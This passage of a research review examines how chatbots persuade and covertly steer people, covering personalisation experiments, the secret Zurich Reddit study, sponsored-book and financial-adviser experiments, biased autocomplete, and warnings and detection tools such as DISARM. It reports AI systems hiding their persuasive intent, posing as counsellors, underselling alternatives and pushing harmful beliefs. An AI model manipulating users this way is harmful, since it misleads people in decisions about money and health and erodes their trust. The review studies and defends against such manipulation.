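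This training raised three small open models' scores on one test of following a user's preferences by 27 to 41 percentage points. Qwen and Llama also improved on two standard tests of reasoning about beliefs, while OLMo improved on one and got worse on the other. The records are invented, and Wang and colleagues don't present them as measurements of real minds. But the method doesn't require the Oracle to be helpful, so an Oracle that used the record to sell a fund could teach a model to do the same.

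### Personalised against generic persuasion

A chatbot could know a good deal about its user and gain nothing from it. To find out whether the knowledge adds persuasive power, researchers have to compare a chatbot that has it with the same chatbot without it:

$$\text{gain} = \overline{\Delta b}_{\text{personalised}} - \overline{\Delta b}_{\text{generic}}.$$

The bars show averages across participants. Comparing a personalised chatbot with a human opponent, or with no message at all, would mix the gain from personalisation with whatever makes the chatbot persuasive in general.

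Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, had ChatGPT write adverts and appeals for particular personalities and moral outlooks. For example, they prompted it to write one iPhone advert for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic" and another for someone reserved and quiet. The more extraverted participants were, the more they preferred the first advert. The researchers found the same pattern of matching for openness and conscientiousness, but not for agreeableness. Telling people that an AI had tailored the adverts to personalities made no significant difference.

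Political messages, however, were not clearly more persuasive when tailored. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024), people answered questions about their backgrounds and politics, and GPT-4 used the answers to write each of them a message of about 200 words. On average, these messages were no more persuasive than generic ones, and on sanctions against China and support for NATO they were significantly less persuasive. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages had no clear advantage on controversial American issues.

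In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had people debate either GPT-4 or another person for about ten minutes. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* gave models each participant's rating of the issue and their written reasons for it. The researchers put this information in the model's instructions or used it in training, sometimes with nine further facts about the person.

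*Sensed but Not Told* used information that people don't choose to give. Participants wore a virtual-reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size while GPT-4 Turbo argued against one of their opinions. In half the conversations, the model received these measurements with instructions to infer the person's state and adapt to it.

| Study | Participants | What the AI knew | Comparison | Effect |
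|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues | 1,788 in seven sub-studies | Personality, political or moral profile | Messages that matched the person's profile against messages that didn't | Matched messages had more influence overall; three of four personality traits predicted a preference for the matching advert |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | A large online sample | Up to nine demographic and political facts, self-reported | Tailored against generic message | 4.83 against 6.20 points; no significant difference |
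| Salvi and colleagues | 900 | Six demographic facts, self-reported | Personalised against generic GPT-4 in a live debate | 49% higher odds of greater agreement; not significant (P = 0.07) |
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | 76,977 in three experiments | Opinion on the issue and reasons for it, sometimes with nine other facts | Personalised against non-personalised chatbot | 0.43 points more; never above 1 point with any method |
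| *Sensed but Not Told* | 24 | Heart rate and pupil size | Chatbot with and without the signals and instructions to use them | 0.57 points more on a 7-point scale |

The original paper on GPT-4 in live debates reported that personalised GPT-4 did significantly better than generic GPT-4 (P = 0.04), and it became a standard citation for the dangers of personalisation. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, later corrected a calculation error, which raised the P value to 0.07. The true effect could plausibly lie anywhere from 3% lower odds to 128% higher, so the experiment was too small to distinguish a large benefit from none.

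The paper's best-known figure, an 81% increase in the odds of agreement, compares personalised GPT-4 with human opponents who had no information about the participant. The increase for generic GPT-4 was 22%, which was not statistically significant. The 49% in the table is the advantage of personalised over generic GPT-4, calculated from the two odds ratios (1.812 / 1.219 = 1.49). Human debaters who received the same six facts did no better than those who didn't.

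### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. In the advert experiments, people said which of two messages they found more effective, but a person can prefer an advert written in their own style without wanting the phone any more. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* likewise found that people rated political adverts as more persuasive when they matched the person's openness to new experience. Hackenburg and Margetts measured opinions as well as impressions. People who received a tailored message were about four percentage points more likely to say that it would appeal to someone somewhat similar to them, but their opinions moved no further.

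The studies also gave the AI different kinds of information. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest three reasons why demographic facts might not help. The best argument may be much the same for everyone. GPT-4 may misjudge what particular groups think. Or it may describe a group's average view correctly but miss the variety within the group, so that its messages seem stereotyped. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024), they add that their result doesn't show that personalisation is ineffective, and they expect other experiments to find an advantage.

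*The Levers of Political Persuasion* largely removes the second and third reasons, because its models had each person's own opinion and explanation. The gain from this information was only 0.43 points, whereas a chatbot told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved people 8.34 points. If knowing what people think made chatbots much more persuasive, this experiment would very likely have detected it. *The Hidden Puppet Master* provides similar evidence, since user profiles barely helped to predict how far people's beliefs would shift.

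But the comparison may understate the value of understanding a listener. The conversations lasted seven turns on average, and people discussing a political issue soon reveal what they think. The "generic" chatbot could notice this and adapt, so the experiment measured the benefit of knowing a person's views in advance. In the same study, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a static message from the same model. Some of that difference may come from adapting to the listener, though a conversation also contains more arguments and takes more time. Argyle and colleagues also tested interactive messages and found no clear advantage for them.

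A chatbot that has to guess what its user is like also risks guessing wrong. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) tested appeals for charitable donations in two studies. Personalised appeals raised more money than generic ones in only one of them, while appeals personalised for the wrong sort of person did worse than generic ones in both. In the experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts, messages tailored to false information moved people 3.12 points, half as far as generic messages did. If a correct guess adds $g$ points to the belief shift and a wrong one costs $l$, personalising pays only when the probability $p$ of a correct guess satisfies

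$$pg > (1-p)l, \quad \text{that is, when } p > \frac{l}{g+l}.$$

If a correct guess adds 1 point and a wrong one subtracts 3, the chatbot has to be right more than 75% of the time for guessing to help on average. Most of the experiments gave the AI correct information, so they show what personalisation can do without wrong guesses.

The benefit of personalisation may also depend on how much the AI can write. In the earlier example with ten facts about a fund, an assistant that could mention only three favourable facts gained 12 points by knowing which ones would move the user. If it had mentioned all five favourable facts, the user would have ended up at the same 89%, because the three that mattered would have been among them. An AI that can mention more facts has less need to choose between them. Some of the results fit this explanation. GPT-4 was limited to one or two sentences at each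 stage of the live debates, and GPT-4 Turbo to two sentences per reply in the headset experiment, and there were signs of a sizeable benefit in both studies. The models in *The Levers of Political Persuasion* could write far more and gained little from personalisation. The 200-word political messages fit less well, since they were short and gained nothing. Nobody has tested this by varying length and personalisation together.

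The headset experiment has other weaknesses. The person's opinion moved towards the chatbot's position in 53% of the conversations with sensing and 26% of those without, but the researchers could score only 93 conversations. They also switched on the measurements and the instructions to adapt at the same time. In an earlier trial, judges saw signs of adaptation to emotion in nearly every reply when the model had both, in 15% with the instructions alone, and in 3% with the measurements alone. With sensing on, the chatbot also asked fewer questions and made more flat statements, which might have persuaded people whether or not it had read their state correctly.

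There is still little research on personalisation. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that explicitly personalised its messages. Developers are already designing chatbots that use memory to persuade, and this is where research lags furthest behind. *MERIT* (2026), a system for selling insurance, keeps a summary of each year's conversation with a customer, an estimate of how easily that customer can be persuaded, and a record of which concessions worked. Its customers are personas, so the design shows what a company could store about people but not how much it would gain from this.

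### Profiling real people on Reddit

One experiment profiled real people from their writing without telling them. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Language models read users' earlier posts to infer their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B wrote the replies. For each post, the system generated 16 candidate replies, and a language model chose which one to publish. The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025. Reddit banned the accounts, the researchers' paper was withdrawn from circulation, and the lead researcher received a formal warning.

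*How Far Did They Go* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments, which the moderators had released, and found some use of identity in 67% of them. The AI referred to an identity such as a religion, nationality or age group in 46% of the comments. In 43%, it claimed an identity for itself, sometimes posing as a trauma counsellor or someone with relevant personal experience. The 46% figure probably overstates how often the AI used a user's profile. One of the paper's examples, a comment about teenagers seeking mental health diagnoses, mentions a group that the original post was about.

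The experiment had the right design for testing whether profiling helps, because it included generic replies, personalised replies, and replies from a model trained on comments that had changed people's minds. The accounts did persuade people. Users award a "delta" when someone changes their view, and the publicly reported totals ranged from 6 to 12 deltas per account. But Jaidka and Ahmed couldn't work out whether the personalised replies earned more of them, because the released data don't show which comment belongs to which group. The episode therefore shows that someone can profile strangers and argue with them covertly for four months, but not that the profiles made the arguments more persuasive.

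The comments also relied heavily on other methods. About 75% cited outside sources such as studies or laws, and 65% appealed to personal experience that the AI didn't have. Most human counter-arguments on the forum make no claim to authority.

### Information or insight into the person

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) give reasons to think that AI out-persuades champion debaters because of the information it provides. A better understanding of the listener is another possible explanation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, their updated account of the contests described earlier, the debaters moved people 8.3 points and the AI moved them 4.6 points further. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words.

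Limits on length and speed let coached debaters match the AI's persuasiveness. These limits cut the number of checkable claims the AI made in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasiveness. After controlling for the number of claims, the researchers found no significant difference between AI and humans.

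The limits also lowered people's ratings of how strong the AI's arguments were and how much they had learned, each by about 12 points on a 100-point scale. Their sense that the AI had understood them fell by about 7 points. In 71% of their conversations, the human persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the listener's values or careful listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the others, and the AI's advantage over them was 6 points.

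This evidence also has limits. The researchers told every model to persuade people with information, so they didn't test models that relied on insight into the listener. They didn't vary what the AI knew about its listeners either. The 89% is a correlation, and one possible explanation that Hackenburg and colleagues list is that a large number of claims persuades people partly because some happen to suit the listener. If that is correct, a chatbot that makes many claims can include ones that suit the listener without inferring what the listener thinks.

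*The Levers of Political Persuasion* provides more direct evidence, because its researchers assigned each chatbot's strategy at random. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence made it 2.29 points more persuasive than simply telling it to persuade, over five times the gain from personalisation. Two of the other strategies depended on understanding the listener: moral reframing, which presents an argument in terms of the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's experiences. Both were significantly less persuasive than the basic instruction to persuade.

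Inferring what a user thinks can still help a chatbot persuade them in particular conversations. *Ψ-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models adapt their arguments, describes a conversation in which a client complained that a protest had blocked traffic and bothered their friends. The model inferred that practical points would work better than principles, explained what protests achieve, and led the client to reconsider. The example was chosen because it succeeded, so it can't show how often such inferences change the outcome.

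A chatbot that persuades people by giving them information isn't necessarily more honest than one that persuades them by inferring what they think. In the contests with debaters, inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people were barely more likely to feel lied to when more of the claims were false. A company that wanted to mislead people about public policy would probably gain more from a chatbot that produced claims quickly than from one that knew its users well. Restricting memory and profiling would protect people's privacy but leave most of this persuasive power in place.

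Personalisation could work differently for personal decisions. The facts about a public policy are largely the same for everyone, but the strongest argument against investing may be that a particular saver has debts and no emergency fund. A chatbot that knew about the debts could steer the saver towards investing by not mentioning them. The large experiments on personalisation mostly asked people about politics, so they haven't tested this kind of steering.

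## Whether people notice that they are being influenced

If a chatbot steers a saver by never mentioning their debts, the saver can protect themselves only by noticing the steering as it happens, or by noticing later that their opinion has changed and asking why. Psychologists tested both abilities long before chatbots existed and often found that people did poorly.

### Remembering an earlier opinion

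In Bem and McConnell's 1970 experiment, people who had written an essay against their own view mistook their new opinion for their old one, while the control group remembered its earlier opinions accurately. Nisbett and Wilson explain that people who write such an essay tend to move towards its position if they feel they chose freely to write it, but not if someone forced or heavily bribed them.

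People whose opinions change during a discussion can misremember what they thought before. *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change* (Wolfe and Williams, 2018) describes a 1973 experiment in which Goethals and Reckman put high-school students who agreed about bussing (taking children to other schools to achieve racial integration) into small groups. In each group, someone working for the researchers argued strongly for the opposite side. The students tended to move towards that person's position. They then remembered their original opinions as closer to their new ones than to what they had first reported.

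Wolfe and Williams looked for the same effect after reading, in two experiments with 128 and 117 American students. At the start of term, students rated from 1 to 9 how far they believed that spanking is an effective way to discipline a child. The researchers invited only those with firm views to take part. Six to eleven weeks later, these students read about 1,900 words of one-sided evidence that either supported or contradicted their view. They rated the statement again, handed in their answer, and then tried to recall their first rating.

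The researchers rescored the answers so that 1 meant complete confidence in the side a student had started on and 5 meant unsure. In the first experiment, students who read a text against their view moved from 2.23 to 4.02 on average, but recalled starting at 3.58. They therefore remembered only about a quarter of the change:

$$\frac{4.02 - 3.58}{4.02 - 2.23} = \frac{0.44}{1.79} \approx 0.25.$$

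The second experiment gave almost the same result. Students' opinions changed by 1.74 points, but they remembered a change of only 0.44. Students who remembered the text better were no better at recalling their earlier opinion.

Some of this error was probably ordinary forgetting, since students whose text supported their view also misremembered their starting point, by 0.42 points in each experiment. But the error was about three times as large among students whose text opposed their view. One theory is that people infer their past opinion from their present one, assuming it hasn't changed.

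The findings apply better to people who consult the same assistant for months than to someone who has just finished a ten-minute chat and has had much less time to forget what they used to think. The findings also give researchers a reason for caution, because many studies ask people whether their opinion changed, and an accurate answer depends on remembering the earlier opinion.

### Knowing what caused the change

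Nisbett and Wilson also studied whether people know what has influenced them. In one study, passers-by compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

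In another study, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and later had to name a detergent. The pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20% on average. Students explained that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it. When the researchers asked specifically about the word pairs, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably influenced them. But for some answers, more students reported an influence than could have experienced one.

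People also report being influenced by things that had no effect on them. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students an extract from a novel, with or without a description of a baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to the extract's emotional impact, but 86% of the students who read the description said it had increased the impact.

These studies have had critics for decades. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed earlier research selectively, and that participants' guesses about what the researchers expected could explain their new results. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics misinterpret the stockings experiment because they misidentify what people were introspecting about. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that some shoppers may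 have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish.

They also argued that people can identify an influence when it is both conspicuous and plausible. A chatbot's arguments are usually both, so a user who says a particular argument changed their mind may well be right. But users can't easily point to something the chatbot left out, even if the omission had a larger effect.

### Choosing a book with a chatbot that promotes some titles

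In their 2026 experiments on commercial persuasion, Salvi and colleagues tested whether shoppers notice this kind of influence. They asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495. The researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the titles as sponsored but did not tell most participants. Some participants used a search engine, and the others talked to one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The results were similar for all five models.

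Detection accuracy is the share of the books a participant named as favoured that were sponsored. Participants who reported no bias scored zero.

| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that listed sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
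| Chatbot with instructions to persuade, plus a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and to hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Replacing the search engine with a chatbot made no significant difference to how often people picked one, but when the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people, the rate nearly tripled.

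Detection accuracy was low mainly because few people suspected anything. Only 22.3% of those who used the persuading chatbot without labels reported any bias. Among those who did, an average of 80.1% of the books they named were sponsored. Multiplying the two percentages gives the 17.9% in the table. All the participants had agreed to take part in studies involving deception, so ordinary shoppers might be even less suspicious.

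The chatbot's tactics help explain why people didn't notice them. It praised sponsored books in nearly every conversation, but praise didn't predict which conversations ended with the shopper choosing one. The best predictors were caveats about the other books and short, flat descriptions of them. The models chose their own tactics, so this is a correlation. If the tactics did cause the choices, shoppers could have detected the influence only by noticing that the chatbot was underselling books they knew little about.

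Participants could then keep their book or exchange it for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant differences between the groups. After the researchers revealed the purpose of the experiment and which titles were sponsored, participants chose again. The share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points in each group with a persuading chatbot, so most of those who had kept it still did. In the search group, the share fell by 1.2 points, which was not statistically significant.

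Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had created genuine conviction. But most participants preferred a dollar to a book from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40, so they can't have cared much about their choice. The researchers also picked the sponsored titles at random, so those books were as likely to be good as any others. Someone who learned that a chatbot had promoted a fund because of its high fees would have a much better reason to change their mind.

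### The cost of hiding the intent

When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intent, it became much less persuasive because it stopped doing much of what had worked. It had written 67 more words about each sponsored book than about each of the others, but now wrote only 29 more. It also no longer gave most of the other books noticeably flat descriptions, and it hedged about them less often. Together, differences in tactics and wording accounted for over 90% of the drop in persuasiveness.

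The chatbot told to persuade increased sponsored choices by 34 percentage points compared with the one that only listed sponsored books first. The chatbot that also hid its intent increased them by 14 points. The published figures imply that about 10% of people reported bias when the chatbot only listed the books first. This rose to 22.3% with persuasion and 14.6% with hidden persuasion. By a rough calculation, hiding the intent therefore removed about 60% of both the additional sponsored choices and the additional reports of bias, so it would be worthwhile for a company only if getting caught was expensive.

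The result may also help explain why eight weeks of covert argument had so little effect in the experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla. Earlier evidence suggested that secrecy should make a chatbot more persuasive, since people resist more when they know its purpose. A company can withhold that information without changing the conversation, but a chatbot that must also avoid looking persuasive has to argue less forcefully.

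When a chatbot hid its attempts to persuade, its users still chose sponsored books nearly twice as often as people who used a search engine, and fewer than one in ten identified what the chatbot had promoted.

### Writing with a slanted assistant

A model can also influence people by suggesting words as they write. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an early experiment by Maurice Jakesch in which more than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant whose suggestions were slanted for or against social media. They were twice as likely as people without an assistant to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant's side, and significantly more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

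In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch's team reported that people noticed the writing assistant's slant more often when it went against their own view. Even then, only 30% noticed it, and more than half called the suggestions balanced and reasonable. When the assistant agreed with them, 34% recognised its effect on their argument, slightly more than when it disagreed, perhaps because they accepted more of its suggestions. The people whose opinions the assistant had most room to change were therefore slightly less likely to recognise its influence.

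In March 2026, Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues published two experiments with 2,582 people that extended this work. Participants wrote short essays on issues such as whether schools should use standardised tests, according to Science News Explores' *Sneaky*. Their opinions moved towards the assistant's position, by about half a point on a five-point scale according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*. Their opinions moved even when they didn't accept the suggested text. Most people noticed neither the bias nor its influence.

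The suggestions also influenced people more as autocomplete than similar suggestions did in another form, according to the summary in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues* (2026). So the information in them can't fully explain the change. Autocomplete may have had more influence because people who believe they wrote something freely may take it as their own opinion, as with Bem and McConnell's essay writers. That wouldn't explain why people changed their views without accepting the suggestions, unless reading the suggestions also affected what they wrote next.

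The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and others afterwards, but neither warning reduced the shift in their attitudes, according to the preprint *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*. Williams-Ceci told Neuroscience News, in *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, that this was surprising because both kinds of warning had protected people from misinformation in earlier research.

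### Warnings before a conversation

A warning can work better before a conversation about politics. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Some participants first read that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue. Everyone then talked to a model that tried to change their opinion. GPT-4.1 argued about housing in the first experiment, and Grok 4.5 argued about one of 15 political questions in the second.

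The warning reduced the change in opinion by 48% overall (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). Some people in the second experiment also learned which side the model would argue for, but this did not reduce the change any further. Most participants could probably have worked out the side themselves, since the model usually argued against them.

The warning may have reduced the model's influence by more than the measured 48%. People with strong first opinions often give milder answers the second time, even if nobody has persuaded them. Because the model usually argued against people's first opinion, the measured persuasion would include some of this drift. A warning can't prevent the drift, so it would have removed more than 48% of the change the model caused. The absolute benefit was small, about 2 points on a 100-point scale when the researchers combined the results.

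Warning people that an AI can make mistakes may do little to stop them following its bad advice, but still reduce how much of its bias they keep afterwards. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, people classified samples of dark and light cells with help from a simulated AI that gave wrong advice on one type of sample. While they had its help, people who had been warned got 32% of those samples wrong, and people who hadn't been warned got 35% wrong. In the next phase, the error rates were 15% for people who had been warned, 24% for people who hadn't, and 6% for people who had never had the AI's help.

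### Flags during a conversation

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) put the warning inside the conversation. They had 488 Americans ask a chatbot for advice on a subject they were unsure about. The chatbot had instructions to steer them towards a harmful belief without revealing that it had an agenda. For example, if someone asked about managing money, it would encourage high-risk decisions. Each person sent seven to ten messages.

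About half the participants used an interface called DISARM. After the chatbot's third reply, they saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, each manipulative reply had a tag below it that classified the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Participants could click the tag to see the relevant phrase, the name of the tactic, how it might affect them, and the hidden incentive behind it. A separate summary showed how often the chatbot had used such tactics.

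On average, people moved 15.3 points towards the harmful belief without DISARM and 3.3 points with it, a 78% reduction. Individual results varied almost as much with DISARM (standard deviation 22.6 points) as without it (25.0 points), so the small average doesn't mean that everyone was safe.

Few DISARM users challenged the chatbot's motives, even though they could see the tags. The researchers classified about 41% of these users' 1,927 messages as showing no resistance, 28% as arguing with the substance of the advice, and fewer than 5% as challenging the chatbot's intent. Users who went along with the chatbot more often tended to move further towards its goal, but this may be because people who are hard to persuade argue more. The low average shift suggests that many people discounted the advice without saying so.

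### Why some warnings worked better than others

The "Sponsored" labels in the book experiments did much less. They reduced sponsored choices from 61.2% to 55.5%, and the difference was not statistically significant. If the 22.4% in the search group is the baseline, the labels removed about 15% of the persuading chatbot's effect:

$$\frac{61.2 - 55.5}{61.2 - 22.4} = \frac{5.7}{38.8} \approx 0.15.$$

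The comparable figures are 48% for the warning before political conversations and 78% for DISARM, although the three experiments measured different things.

One likely reason is that a label describes the product, while the shopper needs to know about the advice. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the labels without connecting them to the way the chatbot argued. After the debriefing, the share of people who kept their book fell as much among those who had seen labels as among those who hadn't, which supports this explanation. A label could also help the chatbot persuade people, because the chatbot occasionally presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. Some people may have noticed the labels but seen nothing biased about openly promoting a book. They would have scored zero for detection, so the 35.1% may understate how much people knew.

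People who start to doubt a chatbot's advice also need something else to rely on. Someone who distrusts its argument about housing can keep their existing opinion. The book buyers may have had no opinion about the titles, and the researchers had asked them not to look anything up online. DISARM worked even though its users discussed subjects they were unsure about, so a prior opinion can't be essential. Its tags may have helped by identifying the phrases to discount, but Smith and colleagues tested all the features together and can't tell which ones mattered.

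Autocomplete gives people even less to resist, because they aren't reading someone else's argument and may regard the sentence they end up with as their own. People who are warned that the suggestions are biased may still not know what they would have written without help.

The difference may also come partly from what people were doing when researchers measured the effect. The shoppers chose a book they expected to receive, while DISARM's users moved a slider after repeated notices that the chatbot was manipulating them. Some may have put the slider back near its original position because they didn't want to look gullible. Their stated intention to follow the chatbot's advice also fell less than their opinion of its ethics. Researchers would have to test labels, general warnings and tags on the same decision, preferably with money at stake, to find out how much of the 78% is real protection.

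### Detecting an objective nobody has disclosed

Smith and colleagues had the chatbot plan each reply before writing it, choosing at most one manipulative tactic and one hidden incentive. The DISARM interface displayed what was in the plan, so it has never had to detect a hidden objective. People using an ordinary chatbot have no access to such a plan, so a tool would have to detect manipulation from the conversation alone.

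The researchers tried this and gave up. Two of them labelled 100 replies independently, and a language model labelled them too. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is how often two judges agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. It is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The two researchers scored between 0.35 and 0.49 with each other, but the language model scored at most 0.11 with them. If chance agreement were 50%, the researchers would agree on 68% to 74% of replies, and the model would agree with them on no more than about 55%. A better model could improve on that, but developers would first need a standard for what counts as manipulation, and careful human judges often disagreed.

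Even a much better detector could flag mostly honest replies if manipulation were rare. Suppose it catches 80% of manipulative replies and wrongly flags 10% of honest ones. If 20 replies out of 1,000 are manipulative, it flags 16 of those and 98 of the 980 honest ones, so only 14% of its flags are correct. If half the replies were manipulative, 89% of its flags would be correct. DISARM's test resembled the second case, because everyone in it talked to a manipulative chatbot.

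Omissions are even harder to detect, because a fee that the chatbot never mentions leaves no phrase to highlight. DISARM's list of 17 tactics includes flattery, false scarcity and appeals to authority, which appear in a reply's wording. Salvi and colleagues could measure how the chatbot undersold some books because they had the transcripts and knew which titles were sponsored. They recommend separating recommendations from commercial goals and having independent auditors check chatbots' instructions and behaviour. An auditor with many conversations could find a pattern that a single shopper would miss.

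Smith and colleagues suggest using the chatbot's internal plans to stop manipulative replies before users see them. This would require the chatbot's operator to cooperate, and a company hiding a commission would have little reason to. It also might not stop flattery that a model learned from being trained for approval, since the model may flatter users without any plan to manipulate them.

### Distrust of honest advice

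A warning could also do harm by making people ignore good advice. In the DISARM experiment, people who saw the tags trusted the chatbot's intentions less, rating them 3.5 out of 7 compared with 5.0 in the other group. This distrust was justified, because the chatbot was trying to mislead them. But after the researchers revealed its purpose, both groups trusted AI assistants in general less than before. The belief that such assistants have their users' best interests in mind fell further among people who had seen the tags.

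Orchinik and Rand found that their warning did not significantly reduce trust in generative AI. The estimated fall was 0.8 points out of 100, and a fall of more than about 2.4 points is unlikely. This is encouraging, but people can report the same trust in AI as before and still give less weight to what a particular chatbot tells them. DiGiuseppe and Robison tested a warning that did make a chatbot's accurate corrections less effective. But that warning was about bias against the participant's own party, so a more neutral one might do less harm.

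People may also make the opposite mistake and trust whatever the tool doesn't flag. Smith and colleagues worry that an interface like theirs could reassure people that they can safely keep talking to a manipulative chatbot when they should leave. Their participants had to send at least seven messages, so the experiment couldn't show whether the tags would have persuaded anyone to stop.

Neither Smith and colleagues nor Orchinik and Rand gave their warnings to people talking to an honest adviser. Researchers would need to do that to learn whether a warning makes people more discerning or merely harder to persuade. A warning that halved the influence of all advice would protect a saver from a sales pitch for a risky fund, but it would also make another saver less likely to listen when a chatbot rightly told them to pay off their debts first.

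## Which subjects of conversation carry the most risk

Warnings can put people off good advice, so it helps to know which subjects need them most. A subject is riskier when someone gains from steering the user, when the user can't check the advice, when beliefs about it change easily, when the resulting act is hard to undo, and when many people ask about it. These factors don't always occur together, so a chatbot that rarely talks anyone out of a medical treatment might still do far more harm than one that easily talks people into buying a different novel.

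### Who gains from steering

Financial advisers had a motive to mislead their clients long before chatbots existed. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, cite a study in which Indian life insurance agents, who earned commission, recommended products that were worse than the alternatives in every circumstance. European law forbids firms to give staff incentives to recommend one investment when another would suit the client better. Greubel and colleagues want regulators to make clear that a similar limit applies to programming a chatbot to favour a product.

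In conversations about health, those who benefit from a chatbot's answers may have no control over the chatbot. Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) describes a test of six chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers asked them common questions about Alzheimer's disease, autism and cerebral palsy, conditions linked to stem cell treatment. The chatbots directed users to potentially misleading information from private medical providers. A clinic can evidently benefit without paying the chatbot's owner if the chatbot finds and repeats the clinic's claims. An inspection that only looked for a hidden objective in the chatbot's instructions would miss this problem.

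A company can profit when a person stops speaking to a friend and relies on its chatbot instead. Sabour and colleagues imagine an assistant that presents withdrawing from other people as a way to relieve stress, while trying to make the user dependent or sell a premium subscription, though they did not observe a company doing this. Training a chatbot to win users' approval could also encourage dependence, even if the company doesn't intend it.

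Sellers and political campaigns both have obvious motives to influence people, but a shop can run its own assistant and tell it to promote certain goods, while a campaign first has to get voters' attention.

### Advice the user cannot check

Greubel and colleagues at the University of Bayreuth built an experiment around a financial choice whose right answer is hard to work out.

Participants decided how much of 100 units of experimental money to put into an index fund in each of six periods, then chose between two providers. Both funds tracked the same invented index and differed only in their fees. Provider A took 2 units from each purchase and 9% of the final value, while provider B took 6 units and 3%. An investor who puts in $x$ units each period ends up with

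$$R = (x - \beta)(1 - \alpha)M,$$

where $\beta$ is the purchase fee, $\alpha$ is the fee on the final value, and $M$ depends only on how the index performs. Because $M$ is the same for both providers, the better one stays better whatever the market does. With 50 units, A leaves $48 \times 0.91 = 43.7$ times $M$ and B leaves $44 \times 0.97 = 42.7$ times $M$, so A is better. With 100 units, the figures are 89.2 and 91.2, so B is better. The answer changes at about 67 units.

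Without advice, 64% of investors chose the better provider. Others first talked to a chatbot adviser, which promoted a randomly chosen provider. The chatbot was OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, which picked the better provider 99% of the time when the researchers asked it neutrally.

| Adviser | Chose the better provider when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better provider when the adviser promoted the worse one |
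|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with no stated owner | 87% | 34% |
| Chatbot from the investor's bank | 90% | 35% |
| Lay person on commission | 80% | 49% |
| Professional financial adviser on commission | 82% | 38% |

The chatbot with no stated owner therefore raised the share of good choices by almost 24 percentage points or cut it by 29, depending on its instructions. It did this even though investors most often sent just one message. Lay advisers had significantly less effect in both directions. Professional advisers came closer to the chatbots' effect. When they promoted the worse provider, the difference was not statistically significant, but only 200 investors had a professional adviser.

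Investors with the bank's chatbot knew that another participant, playing the bank, would receive a bonus that depended on their choice, but this did not weaken the chatbot's influence. By contrast, DiGiuseppe and Robison made a chatbot less persuasive by warning people that it was biased against their party, which told them the direction of the bias. The investors didn't know which provider would earn the bank its bonus, so they couldn't tell which recommendation to distrust unless they could compare the fees themselves.

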